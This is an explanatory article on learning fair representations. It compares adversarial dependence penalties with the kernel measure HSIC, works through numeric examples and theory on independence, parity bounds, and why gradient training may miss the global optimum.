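# HSIC and related kernel dependence measures as losses for learning fair representations, and why gradient training may miss the best solution

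## Fair representations, independence and the game against an adversary

A fair representation is a learned encoding of data that keeps what a prediction task needs and drops information about a sensitive attribute such as gender, race or age. Researchers usually obtain one by training an encoder on a loss with one term that rewards accurate prediction of the task's target and another that penalises statistical dependence between the encoding and the sensitive attribute. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, trace the approach at least as far back as a 2013 paper by Richard Zemel and colleagues. Much of the later disagreement is about how to measure this dependence and whether gradient training finds the encoder with the lowest loss.

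An employer might screen job applications with software while a separate company prepares the data. The company turns each application into a vector of perhaps a few hundred numbers and gives the employer only the vector. The employer may then fit any model to these vectors, such as one that predicts job performance or one that predicts who will leave within a year. None of these models should be able to use the applicant's gender.

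Deleting the gender field does not achieve this. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, blame "redundant encodings", other features from which a model can predict the missing one. Text contains many of them. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026), a simple linear model predicted applicants' self-reported gender from vectors of their admissions files with an AUC of 99.6%. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 50% is guessing.) Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, removed explicit gender cues from synthetic CVs and ran them through nine embedding models. Gender leakage fell substantially but did not disappear.

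It is standard to separate the company that encodes the data from the employer that makes predictions. McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017), in *Provably Fair Representations*, describe a data producer, a data user and a regulator; in lending these might be a credit bureau, a bank and a government authority. The producer is responsible for fairness because the user may have an incentive only to predict accurately. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, set a strict standard for such encodings, counting a representation as fair only if every possible downstream model, on every task, stays within a chosen limit of unfairness.

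### Fairness as independence

X is the application and f is the encoder, so the representation is Z = f(X). The employer wants to predict the target Y, which is whether the applicant would do the job well. The sensitive attribute S is gender. The employer's model g takes Z and returns a prediction Ŷ = g(Z), which is 1 for "interview" and 0 for "reject".

Demographic parity requires Ŷ to be independent of S. For a yes-or-no decision and two groups, this means

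P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1),

so men and women get interviews at the same rate. The demographic parity gap is the absolute difference between the two rates. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "80% rule" compares the same rates as a ratio, which can give a different verdict: interview rates of 50% and 40% pass, while 15% and 5% fail, though both pairs lie ten points apart.

Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, requires Ŷ to be independent of S *given Y*. Among applicants who would do the job well, men and women must get interviews at the same rate, and likewise among those who would not. A perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds, but it violates demographic parity whenever the groups have different base rates (shares with Y = 1).

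Now suppose that Z is independent of S, which means that the vectors of men and the vectors of women have the same distribution. Pick any model g, and let A be the set of vectors to which g assigns "interview". The interview rate for men is the probability that a man's vector lands in A, and the rate for women is the probability that a woman's vector does. Since the distributions are the same, these probabilities are equal and the parity gap is zero. The argument doesn't depend on Y or on the choice of g, so it holds even if the employer chooses g in order to discriminate.

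The guarantee holds only if g uses Z alone. It no longer applies if an employer also uses an applicant's first name, which can reveal the attribute. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) make this condition explicit in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, where they require that neither the model nor its decision threshold use the attribute.

Real encoders reach independence only approximately, and McNamara and colleagues proved a version of the argument for that case. If e is the average of the error rates on the two groups for the best possible predictor of S from Z, then the parity gap of any decision made from Z is at most 1 − 2e. For example, if the best gender predictor misclassifies 45% of men and 45% of women, no decision made from Z can have a parity gap above 10 points. A weaker predictor makes more errors, so a bound calculated from its error rates may be too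 low. Luo and colleagues add that estimates from the training data can also be too low because of overfitting.

For equalized odds, the same reasoning applies within each value of Y. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) proved in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* that if Z is independent of S both among the good performers and among the rest, every model built on Z satisfies equalized odds. The choice between the two kinds of independence matters a good deal. Parikh and colleagues trained encoders for each kind on several datasets, and in one condition removed half the positive examples from the group with the lower base rate. On the tabular benchmark Dutch, they then trained models called probes to predict S from the frozen representation.

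| Result on Dutch | No fairness term | Z independent of S | Z independent of S given Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe's AUC for S | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Parity gap | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Equalized odds gap | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| AUC on the target | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

Enforcing plain independence achieved parity but made equalized odds much worse. Parikh and colleagues conclude that independence is the wrong goal when base rates differ. They deliberately widened the base-rate gap, so the size of the effect may not be typical, but it is a theorem that no informative yes-or-no predictor satisfies both parity and equalized odds when base rates are unequal. They also found that parity did not hold when the base rates changed. An encoder trained where the base rates were equal had a parity gap of 0.02, which grew to 0.19 when they tested it on a population with a large base-rate gap.

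An older objection, from Hardt and colleagues, is that parity lets an employer choose men carefully and women carelessly, as long as it interviews both at the same rate. Equalized odds, however, assumes that the label Y is accurate. If "good performer" records the opinions of biased managers, equal error rates measured against those opinions mean little, and McNamara and colleagues note that a measure that ignores past decisions may then be more suitable. A penalty on the dependence between Z and S aims for independence, so the objections to parity apply to it however well the optimisation goes.

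### The loss and the adversary

Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti (2021), in *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning*, write the training problem in a general form. Choose the encoder f to minimise

(1 − λ) · min over g of E[loss(g(Z), Y)] + λ · Dep(Z, S), with Z = f(X) and 0 ≤ λ < 1.

Here E is an average over the population, and the inner minimum represents the best target predictor available for a given encoder. Dep is a measure of dependence that is zero only when Z and S are independent. The trade-off weight λ sets how much fairness counts relative to usefulness. At λ = 0 the encoder is trained without regard to S, and as λ approaches 1 independence dominates. Training once at each of several values of λ traces a trade-off curve, and someone must then choose a point on it.

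The adversarial version puts a second model in the place of Dep. An adversary h receives Z and predicts S. If even the best adversary predicts badly, Z reveals little, so the dependence term becomes minus the best adversary's loss:

(1 − λ) · min over g of E[loss(g(Z), Y)] − λ · min over h of E[loss(h(Z), S)].

Because of the minus sign, training changes the encoder's parameters to raise the adversary's loss and the adversary's parameters to lower it. A problem in which one player minimises what the other maximises is called a min-max problem. With the common cross-entropy loss and equal numbers of men and women, the best adversary against an independent Z answers "50%" every time, at a loss of about 0.69. The new term's minimum, reached at independence, is therefore about −0.69 rather than zero. This constant offset does not affect which encoder is best.

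Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, train with gradient descent-ascent. They take a step on the encoder and target predictor to lower the combined loss while holding the adversary fixed, then a step on the adversary to raise the loss while holding the other two fixed. They also prove that, with a suitable adversary loss, the best adversary's score is an upper limit on the parity gap of any classifier that uses Z. However, the formula requires the best adversary against each encoder, and training uses only the current one.

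### Kernels, gradient steps and optima

The second network can be avoided by using a kernel, a function that takes two data points and returns a number for how similar they are. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²), equals 1 when a and b coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart; the bandwidth σ sets how quickly. A weighted sum of a new point's similarities to some fixed data points is a function of the new point. Functions of this form, together with their limits, make up the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). Sadeghi and colleagues build their 2021 encoder from such sums, with one weight for each training example in each coordinate of Z, so learning the encoder means choosing a table of weights. Kernels can also measure dependence. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) does this by adding up squared covariances between functions of Z and functions of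 S.

Most encoders are neural networks with far too many parameters to search exhaustively. Training instead uses the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each parameter, to move every parameter a little way downhill. Computing the gradient over all the data takes a lot of computation, so practitioners estimate it from a minibatch, a small random sample of perhaps a few hundred examples. The resulting step, called a stochastic gradient step, is noisy but, for an ordinary average loss, correct on average. In *FAIRSPLIT*, Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026) train with HSIC this way, computing it with a Gaussian kernel on each minibatch.

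Where such steps end up depends on the shape of the loss. For example, the one-parameter loss L(w) = 3w⁴ − 4w³ − 12w² has slope 12w(w + 1)(w − 2), so its stationary points, where the slope is zero, are w = −1, w = 0 and w = 2. The point w = 0 is a local maximum. The point w = −1 is a local optimum, with a loss of −5, lower than anywhere nearby. The global optimum is at w = 2, where the loss is −32. Gradient descent that starts at w = −0.5 and takes small steps moves to −1 and stays there. Because the slope is zero at both optima, it doesn't show that the one at w = 2 is better.

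Every stationary point of a convex loss is a global optimum, but fair representation losses are not convex in general, so gradient training can stop at a worse solution. *On the Global Optima of Kernelized Adversarial Representation Learning* (Sadeghi, Yu and Boddeti, 2019) showed that the adversarial problem is non-convex even when the encoder, the target predictor and the adversary are all linear. Gradient descent-ascent may also fail to converge.

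### The price of parity

Some loss of accuracy remains even at the global optimum. Zhao and Gordon proved that for any predictor with a yes-or-no target and two groups,

error in group 0 + error in group 1 ≥ base-rate gap − demographic parity gap.

The proof starts with the difference, within each group, between the base rate (the share of people who are qualified) and the acceptance rate (the share the model accepts). Only the model's mistakes can make these two rates differ, so the difference is at most the group's error rate. The acceptance rates of the two groups differ by the parity gap. By the triangle inequality, the two base rates therefore differ by at most the sum of the parity gap and the two groups' error rates.

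Suppose 60% of the men and 20% of the women in the applicant pool are qualified (Y = 1), and the model satisfies parity exactly. If it selects 40% of each group for interviews, it rejects at least 20 qualified men out of every 100 men and selects at least 20 unqualified women out of every 100 women. At an interview rate of 60%, the men's error rate can be zero but the women's is at least 40%, and at 20% the reverse holds. The two error rates always sum to at least 40 points, so at least one group has an error rate of 20% or more. Allowing a parity gap of 15 points lowers the minimum sum to 25 points.

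The bound weights both groups equally, whatever their size. If women made up a tenth of the applicants and all 40 points of error fell on them, the overall error rate could be as low as 4%, and an employer that looked only at overall accuracy would hardly notice the errors.

Zhao and Gordon also trained networks against an adversary on the Adult dataset, which holds US census records from 1994. The task is to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year, and the base rates are 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women. Without an adversary, the parity gap was 0.189 and the error rates for the two groups summed to 0.275. A moderately weighted adversary greatly reduced the gap, to 0.032, while raising the sum only slightly, to 0.295. Multiplying the adversary's weight by ten reduced the gap only to 0.028 and raised the sum to 0.360. The lower bound on the sum at that last setting is 0.169.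 Noise in the data accounts for some of the difference, since even the network without an adversary made many errors, but the bound is too far below the results to show whether training found the best encoder available.

Researchers have answered that uncertainty in four different ways:

- Train a neural adversary with the encoder, as Madras and colleagues do, and make the adversary as strong as possible.
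- Drop the adversary and minimise HSIC by stochastic gradient steps, as Shkabrii and colleagues do.
- Restrict the encoder and the dependence measure until algebra gives the global optimum exactly, the route that Sadeghi and colleagues took in 2019 and Sadeghi and colleagues extended in 2021.
- Keep gradient training, but redesign it so that one can prove that it converges.

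## The case for training a neural adversary, and what its loss can miss

An employer that wanted to discriminate by gender could fit a model that predicts gender from the vectors. Adversarial training puts the same kind of model into the loss, so it tests the encoder against the misuse the data company wants to prevent. The company doesn't have to choose a kernel or a bandwidth, but it does have to choose a classifier that takes vectors as input. *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2015) describes this classifier as an "adaptive measure of dependence", since it keeps changing as the encoder changes.

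Researchers can attach an adversary to almost any network. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) uses one with the text encoder RoBERTa, and *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) uses one with the features of an image model. The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) calls the technique foundational in the field it covers.

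An adversary can also handle attributes with many values. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning*, object that penalties which compare two groups at a time need a term for every pair, so ten age bands need 45. An adversary needs only one classifier with ten outputs. The objection doesn't apply to HSIC, which also uses a kernel on S. Adversarial training can also target equalized odds if the adversary receives the label Y as a second input, because it can then improve its predictions only by using information about S that Y does not already supply.

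### One training step

Each training step changes the encoder to raise the adversary's loss and changes the adversary to lower it. Suppose Z is a single number, and the encoder gives one man (S = 1) the value z = 0.69. The adversary multiplies z by a weight of 2 and converts the result into an 80% probability that the applicant is a man, for a loss of −ln 0.80 = 0.22. The slope of this loss with respect to z is (0.80 − 1) × 2 = −0.40, so increasing z would reduce the loss, and the encoder must decrease z instead. Many implementations do this with a gradient reversal layer, which passes Z to the adversary unchanged but multiplies the slope by −λ on its way back to the encoder. The encoder therefore receives +0.40λ, and its downhill step lowers z towards 0, where the adversary would predict 50%. The slope with respect to the adversary's weight is (0.80 − 1) × 0.69 = −0.14, so the adversary's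 step raises that weight slightly above 2.

Edwards and Storkey alternate between updating the adversary and updating the other networks, switching after each minibatch. Xie and colleagues update everything at once through gradient reversal. Both methods need an adversary of moderate skill. Edwards and Storkey note that a very competent adversary gives the encoder weak gradients and an incompetent one gives uninformative gradients. They tried freezing the adversary when its accuracy passed 90% and freezing the encoder when the adversary's accuracy fell below 60%, which sometimes helped. In later work, *Adversarial Fair Multi-View Clustering* (2025) gradually raises the weight on the reversed gradient, and the image segmentation study trains its adversary at five times the encoder's learning rate.

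### Designs from 2015 to 2019

Edwards and Storkey trained four networks, including a decoder that reconstructs X from the representation. The decoder helps if other people will reuse the representation for tasks not yet specified. They also used the method to remove surnames printed on photographs of faces. For this, they trained on separate collections of photographs with and without text, and no photograph appeared in both.

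Xie and colleagues dropped the decoder and gave the encoder S as an extra input. This sounds perverse, but an encoder that knows a photograph was taken in the dark can correct for the darkness. They also worked out what the game optimises when both classifiers are the best possible. The encoder then minimises

H(Y|Z) − γ · H(S|Z),

where γ is the fairness weight and H(S|Z), the conditional entropy, is the average uncertainty about S that remains once Z is known. If S is irrelevant to the task, as lighting is to a person's identity, one encoder can achieve the best value of both terms. If S and Y are related, as in most fairness problems, the terms compete and γ decides between them.

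*Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) moves the adversary to the end of the model, where its only input is the prediction Ŷ, or Ŷ and Y for equalized odds. It also removes any component of the predictor's gradient that lies along the adversary's gradient, because a step that improves the prediction could otherwise help the adversary too. In the paper's toy example, an input u averages one point higher when S = 1 than when S = 0. An ordinary model gave u and S weights of 0.7 each. With the adversary, the weights became 0.6 and −0.6, so the model relied on u − S, which has the same distribution in both groups. Deleting S from the inputs would have left the one-point difference in u.

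An adversary that receives only the prediction and the label protects only that prediction, which is not enough for a company that sells vectors customers may use for other predictions. Madras and colleagues compared this adversary with one that receives Z, using health insurance records with age as the sensitive attribute. They froze each encoder and trained new models on its output to predict ten medical conditions that had not been used to train the encoder. The encoder trained with the adversary that received Z gave the smallest equalized odds gap on seven of the ten tasks, compared with one task for the encoder whose adversary received only the prediction and the label.

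In *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, Roy and Boddeti (2019) train the encoder to maximise the entropy of the adversary's output rather than the adversary's loss. Suppose S has three categories and the true one is the first. An adversary that outputs probabilities of (0.33, 0.17, 0.50) has the same loss as one that outputs (0.33, 0.33, 0.33), although the first output is more informative. Maximising entropy pushes the output towards equal probabilities. The adversary still minimises its cross-entropy, so the game is no longer zero-sum. The encoder's step also needs no sensitive labels, so it can use data from applicants who never stated their gender.

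The three-category example is a weaker objection to the original loss than it seems. If the output (0.33, 0.17, 0.50) is accurate, the people who receive it belong to the three categories in those proportions, and the adversary's average loss over them is 1.01, below the 1.10 of the uniform case. An optimal adversary always outputs the true probabilities of S given Z, so its average loss equals the average entropy of its output. The two versions of the loss therefore rank encoders identically when the adversary is optimal and differ only when it is not.

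*Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (Klein and Nabi, 2025) refines the entropy version for attributes with many classes, such as the identity of a face. Its "focal entropy" aims mainly to make a face hard to distinguish from those that most resemble it. This seems unlikely to produce independence, because the target assigns more probability to the similar faces than to the rest, so a representation that met it would still narrow down who the person is. On three of their five datasets, including Adult, Klein and Nabi counted every class as similar, which makes focal entropy the same as ordinary entropy, so any gains there must come from other parts of the design.

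### Squared error and mean independence

When S is a number, such as age, the natural loss for the adversary is squared error. Write m(Z) = E[S|Z] for the average of S among people with a given representation. For any adversary h,

E[(S − h(Z))²] = E[(S − m(Z))²] + E[(m(Z) − h(Z))²].

The cross term vanishes because S − m(Z) averages to zero at every value of Z. The best adversary is therefore h = m, with loss Var(S) − Var(m(Z)). An adversary that ignores Z and always predicts E[S] has loss Var(S). The best adversary does no better than this constant prediction exactly when m(Z) does not vary, that is, when E[S|Z] = E[S]. This condition is called mean independence, and Sadeghi and colleagues prove in their 2021 paper that an optimal squared-error adversary can enforce only this condition.

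For example, suppose age S is coded as −1 for young, 0 for middle-aged and 1 for old, with a third of applicants in each band, and Z = S². Applicants with Z = 0 are all middle-aged, so their average S is 0. Those with Z = 1 are half young and half old, so their average is also 0. The best adversary therefore always predicts 0, and its loss is 2/3, the same as without Z and so the maximum. Yet Z reveals exactly who is middle-aged, so an employer could use it to interview all of the middle-aged applicants and nobody else, a parity gap of 100 percentage points.

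The problem comes from coding age as a single number. If the adversary instead predicts three yes-or-no indicators, one for each age band, its lowest possible total squared error falls from 2/3 without Z to 1/3 with Z. The mean of each indicator is the probability of that band, so if none of the three means depends on Z, age band and Z are fully independent. For the same reason, squared error can detect any dependence between Z and a two-valued attribute.

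### Correlation in place of squared error

Adeli, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Learning with Statistical Independence to Mitigate Bias*, object to squared error for a different reason: an encoder can increase it without hiding any information about S. Suppose an adversary predicts age with errors that average zero. If a change in the encoder shifts every prediction by ten years, the mean squared error rises by 100, but the predictions are as informative as before. They therefore score the adversary by the squared correlation between its predictions and S, which lies between 0 and 1 and is unaffected by such shifts. Each iteration first updates the encoder and target predictor on the task, then updates the adversary to raise the squared correlation, and finally updates the encoder to lower it. They compute the correlation over a whole minibatch because it is not an average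 of individual errors.

This fixes a problem with lagging adversaries, since a fully retrained one would undo the shift. It enforces at most mean independence, because by the paper's theorem, every function of Z has zero covariance with S exactly when E[S|Z] = E[S]. In the age example, every function of Z has zero correlation with S.

Adeli and colleagues then argue that the output of a yes-or-no classifier built on Z will be fully independent of S. This is wrong because the theorem shows that the average of S does not change with the prediction, whereas their argument requires that the average prediction not change with S. The employer that interviews only the middle-aged is a counterexample.

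Their experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. One task was to distinguish 122 patients with HIV from 223 controls using brain scans, without relying on age, because the patients were about six years older on average. They measured the remaining dependence with distance correlation, which is zero only under full independence. The squared distance correlation was 0.21 with no adversary, 0.22 with the squared-error adversary from Sadeghi and colleagues' 2019 paper, and 0.05 with the correlation adversary. The network trained with the correlation adversary also diagnosed HIV slightly more accurately than the one trained with no adversary. The reductions were smaller on photographs of faces, where the attribute was skin shade: from 0.17 to 0.12 with one network and from 0.29 to 0.23 with another. Removing correlation evidently removes much of the other dependence in some real data,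 but not reliably.

### Whether cross-entropy has the same gap

Sadeghi and colleagues make a broader claim in 2021. They write that neither squared error nor cross-entropy guarantees an adversary that accounts for every kind of dependence, because neither loss is bounded. Their proof covers only squared error, and for cross-entropy with a categorical S the claim is false if the adversary is unrestricted. Let q(s|z) be the adversary's probabilities and p(s|z) the true ones. Then

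average loss = H(S|Z) + average KL(p‖q),

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The best adversary's loss is thus H(S|Z). This equals H(S), the uncertainty about S without Z, only if Z and S are independent, and otherwise it is lower. In the age example, the best loss falls from 1.10 to 0.46 when the adversary receives Z. Zhang and colleagues use this argument to prove that a predictor satisfies parity if the best adversary's loss is H(S).

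The unboundedness of the adversary's loss matters only when the adversary is not the best one. An encoder can raise a fixed adversary's loss without limit, but the best adversary can always ignore Z, so its loss never exceeds H(S). Zhang and colleagues also explain the squared-error gap. Minimising squared error is equivalent to minimising cross-entropy with an adversary that always predicts a normal distribution with fixed variance. Such an adversary can shift the mean but cannot represent how the spread of S changes with Z.

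Real adversaries have limits of this sort too. Suppose Z is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and S = 1 exactly when Z = 0. A logistic regression's prediction can only rise, fall or stay constant as Z increases. By symmetry its best slope is zero, so its loss is 0.64, the same as always predicting the base rate of 1/3. An encoder trained against it would therefore incur no penalty for this representation, even though a network with one hidden layer could predict S perfectly from Z.

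Incomplete training has a similar effect because the KL term makes the measured loss too high, so the representation appears to reveal less than it does. A loss near H(S) may mean that Z is independent of S or that the adversary has learned nothing. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of models that predict students' answers, checks for both. With a strong fairness weight, the adversary's final loss was within 0.005 of H(S), which was 0.536 for free-school-meal status on one dataset. With a weak weight, an adversary predicting gender on another dataset reached 0.666 against a chance level of 0.692, which shows that it could learn. For one architecture, however, the adversary learned nothing even with the weak weight.

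A representation Z can allow a fair amount of unfairness even when the best adversary's loss is only 0.005 below chance. Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, and Z is a single bit that equals 1 for 55% of the men and 45% of the women. The best adversary's cross-entropy is 0.688, compared with 0.693 for chance, yet an employer that interviews everyone whose bit is 1 has a parity gap of ten points. For small dependences, the drop in cross-entropy is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so removing the last few points of the gap barely changes the loss.

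Madras and colleagues avoid this by scoring the adversary as

P(h = 0 | S = 0) + P(h = 1 | S = 1) − 1,

which is 0.10 for the same bit and so equals the parity gap. They acknowledge that a loss of this type can be hard to optimise with gradients. They also give an example against cross-entropy in which the sensitive group is 5% of the population. A one-bit Z equals 1 for 40% of that group and 3% of everyone else, so a decision based on it can have a parity gap of 37 points. The best cross-entropy adversary still gives the minority only a 40% chance when Z = 1, so after rounding it predicts "majority" for everybody. But the loss before rounding is 0.167, against 0.199 for guessing. What misses the dependence here is the rounded prediction, and anyone who monitors the adversary's accuracy rather than its loss would miss it too.

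### How strong the adversary has to be

The theory therefore supports cross-entropy adversaries if they are close to optimal, which is hard to check. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) warns that a strong adversary may recover what an encoder hid from a weak one, and suggests training against several adversaries of increasing strength. *FairITR* (2026), which learns rules for assigning treatments to individuals, proves that its decisions are independent of S at the global optimum of the adversarial game, but gradient training may not reach that optimum.

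Luo and colleagues offer the best current defence of adversaries, which is to stop relying on the one from training. They set aside part of the data, fit a fresh adversary to the finished encoder's vectors, and measure on the held-out part how differently it treats the two groups. For a two-valued S and a yes-or-no prediction, they prove that

parity gap = |Cov(Ŷ, S)| / Var(S),

so the adversary with the largest covariance is also the worst case for parity. If a high-confidence upper limit on its gap is below the user's threshold, the method releases the encoder. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". The confidence level allows for chance variation in the held-out sample, but the guarantee assumes that the adversary is optimal, and in practice Luo and colleagues approximate it by gradient training. An employer with a better model could still exceed the limit.

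Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *KINDER*, object to the whole approach because, if erasure means that a chosen adversary fails, what gets erased depends on the choice of adversary. They instead estimate which directions in a kernel-based feature space separate the groups, and project those directions out. The result still depends on a choice, in this case the family of functions.

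## What HSIC measures and why zero means independence

HSIC also depends on a choice of functions, which the kernels determine, but computing it doesn't require searching those functions for the best adversary. In *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms*, Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues (2005) introduced a short formula that accounts for all the functions at once, using only the similarities between pairs of people.

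### From one covariance to a sum over functions

The covariance of two variables A and B is E[AB] − E[A]E[B]. In the age example, the age code A is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the representation is B = A². Their covariance is zero because A and AB = A³ both average zero.

The dependence shows up if we transform the variables first; for example, the covariance of A² with B is 2/9. In general, two variables A and B are independent exactly when Cov(f(A), g(B)) = 0 for every pair of bounded continuous functions f and g. We can't check every pair, and Gretton, Herbrich and colleagues (2005) point out in *Kernel Methods for Measuring Independence* that the check would be useless in a finite sample anyway, because some pair from so large a family always has a large covariance. The functions therefore have to come from a smaller family.

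HSIC takes functions of Z from the RKHS of a kernel k, and functions of S from the RKHS of a kernel l. Each RKHS has a norm, written ‖f‖, that measures the size of a function. With a Gaussian kernel, a function that oscillates over distances much shorter than the bandwidth has a very large norm, even if its values are small. An RKHS also has an orthonormal basis, a list of functions that have norm 1, are at right angles to each other, and together generate the whole space through weighted sums. If α₁, α₂, … is a basis for the functions of Z and β₁, β₂, … is a basis for the functions of S, then

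HSIC(Z, S) = Σᵢ Σⱼ Cov(αᵢ(Z), βⱼ(S))².

The total is the same for every choice of bases.

With linear kernels, the similarity of two vectors is their inner product, and HSIC is the sum of the squared covariances between the coordinates of Z and those of S. If Z has 100 coordinates and S consists of three age-band indicators, the covariances form a 100-by-3 matrix, and HSIC is the sum of its 300 squared entries. *Nonparametric Independence Testing for Small Sample Sizes* (2014) recommends this case to readers new to the subject. A Gaussian kernel has infinitely many basis functions, so the matrix becomes an infinite object called the cross-covariance operator. The square root of its sum of squares is its Hilbert-Schmidt norm, which gives HSIC its name. Some papers, including *The Minimax Rate of HSIC Estimation for Translation-Invariant Kernels* (2024), use the name for the norm itself, so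 published values are not always comparable. Here HSIC always means the squared norm.

### The age example in full

Suppose we use a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth 1 on A and the linear kernel l(b, b′) = bb′ on B. The linear kernel has a single basis function, β(b) = b. The Gaussian kernel has the basis functions αₙ(a) = aⁿ · exp(−a²/2) / √(n!), for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The sum therefore has one term for each n.

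| n | αₙ(0) | αₙ(±1) | Cov(αₙ(A), B) | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.607 | −0.0874 | 0.00765 |
| 1 | 0 | ±0.607 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.429 | 0.0953 | 0.00908 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.124 | 0.0275 | 0.00076 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.023 | 0.0050 | 0.00003 |

Every odd n gives zero by symmetry, and the terms after n = 6 are negligible. The total is 0.0175.

There is a quicker way when one variable has only two values. The formula that links covariance to the parity gap then extends to any function f:

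Cov(f(A), B) = P(B = 1) · P(B = 0) · (E[f(A) | B = 1] − E[f(A) | B = 0]),

so HSIC is (2/3 × 1/3)² = (2/9)² times a squared distance between the distribution of A when B = 1 and its distribution when B = 0. This distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Its square is the average similarity within the first group, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity between them. Two people with B = 1 have the same age code half the time, with a similarity of 1, and otherwise are two units apart, with a similarity of 0.135. Everyone with B = 0 has the same code. People in different groups are always one unit apart, with a similarity of 0.607. Therefore

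MMD² = (1 + 0.135)/2 + 1 − 2 × 0.607 = 0.3546,

and HSIC = (2/9)² × 0.3546 = 0.0175, as before.

With a two-valued S and a linear kernel on it, HSIC equals P(S = 1)² · P(S = 0)² · MMD², where the MMD compares the representations of the two groups. The factor in front of MMD² shrinks as the groups become less balanced, so the same difference between them adds less to the loss. If one group makes up 5% of the data, the factor is 28 times smaller than it is for equal groups, and a trade-off weight λ that worked on balanced data will probably be too small.

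### Computing HSIC from data

The basis functions drop out of the general formula too. Let (Z′, S′) belong to a second person, drawn independently of the first. Then

HSIC = E[k(Z, Z′) l(S, S′)] + E[k(Z, Z′)] · E[l(S, S′)] − 2 E[ E[k(Z, Z′) | Z] · E[l(S, S′) | S] ].

If Z and S are independent, each of the three expectations equals the product of the average similarities, and the terms cancel to zero. In the age example, the terms sum to 0.2523 + 0.2813 − 0.5161 = 0.0175.

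For a sample of n people, the usual estimate is

tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)².

K is the n-by-n table of similarities between representations, and L is the corresponding table for the sensitive attribute. The matrix H has 1 − 1/n on its diagonal and −1/n everywhere else, and multiplying L by H on both sides centres L by subtracting the row and column averages. The trace, tr, is then the sum of the products of matching entries in K and the centred L. The estimate is large when people with similar representations also tend to have similar attributes.

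For three people with ages −1, 0 and 1, the trace is 0.1576. Dividing by (3 − 1)² = 4 gives 0.0394, more than twice the true value of 0.0175. With a hundred people at each age, the estimate falls to 0.0176. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, divide by n² instead, which gives the exact value for both samples because they are perfectly balanced. On random samples both versions are biased, which matters for the minibatches in stochastic training.

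Gretton, Fukumizu and Sriperumbudur (2009), in *Discussion of: Brownian Distance Covariance*, note that the estimation error shrinks as 1/√n, regardless of the dimensions of the two variables. This is an advantage over methods that estimate densities or sort the data into bins, since almost every bin would be empty in a few hundred dimensions. High-dimensional dependence can still be hard to detect, because the true HSIC may be tiny.

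### Why zero means independence

A kernel is characteristic if any two different distributions of Z give different average similarity functions E[k(·, Z)]. Fukumizu, Gretton and colleagues (2007) chose the name in *Kernel Measures of Conditional Dependence* by analogy with the characteristic function in probability theory, which also identifies a distribution uniquely. Gaussian and Laplace kernels are characteristic, but a linear kernel on real numbers is not, because its average similarity function depends only on the mean of Z.

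If k and l are both characteristic, HSIC(Z, S) = 0 exactly when Z and S are independent. For two groups, this follows from the factorisation above, because HSIC is zero only if the MMD is zero. When k is characteristic, a zero MMD means the two groups' representations have the same distribution.

Gretton (2015), in *A simpler condition for consistency of a kernel independence test*, gives a short proof of the general case. Suppose HSIC is zero, so that Cov(f(Z), g(S)) = 0 for all f and g in the two spaces. Fix one f, and for each set V of attribute values consider the covariance between f(Z) and the indicator that S lies in V. These covariances form a signed measure, which is like a probability distribution except that it can take negative values. Its average similarity function under l is zero, because every g has zero covariance with f. Since l is characteristic, the measure itself must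 be zero, so f(Z) has zero covariance with every indicator of S. Now fix V and repeat the argument for Z, using k. The result is that for all sets U and V,

P(Z in U and S in V) = P(Z in U) · P(S in V),

which is the definition of independence.

The original 2005 theorem assumed universal kernels, which can approximate every continuous function, on closed and bounded domains. The newer condition is easier to satisfy, but *Characteristic and Universal Tensor Product Kernels* (2017) notes that it may not be enough for joint independence of three or more variables. This could affect someone who wants to hide both gender and race, because Z can be independent of each and still reveal the combination. It is safer to treat the pair as one attribute and use a characteristic kernel on pairs.

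Both kernels have to be characteristic for zero HSIC to mean independence, and Gretton shows this with points spread evenly around a circle. With a characteristic kernel on the horizontal coordinate and a linear kernel on the vertical one, HSIC is zero because the average height is zero at every horizontal position. In the age example, HSIC is also zero if we swap the kernels so that the linear one is on A. In general, if the kernel on Z is characteristic and the kernel on S is linear, HSIC is zero exactly when S is mean independent of Z, which is the same problem the squared-error adversary has. The linear kernel on B was sufficient because B has only two values, so every function of B is a constant plus a multiple of B. A Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1 on B would only have changed the result from 0.0175 to 0.0138.

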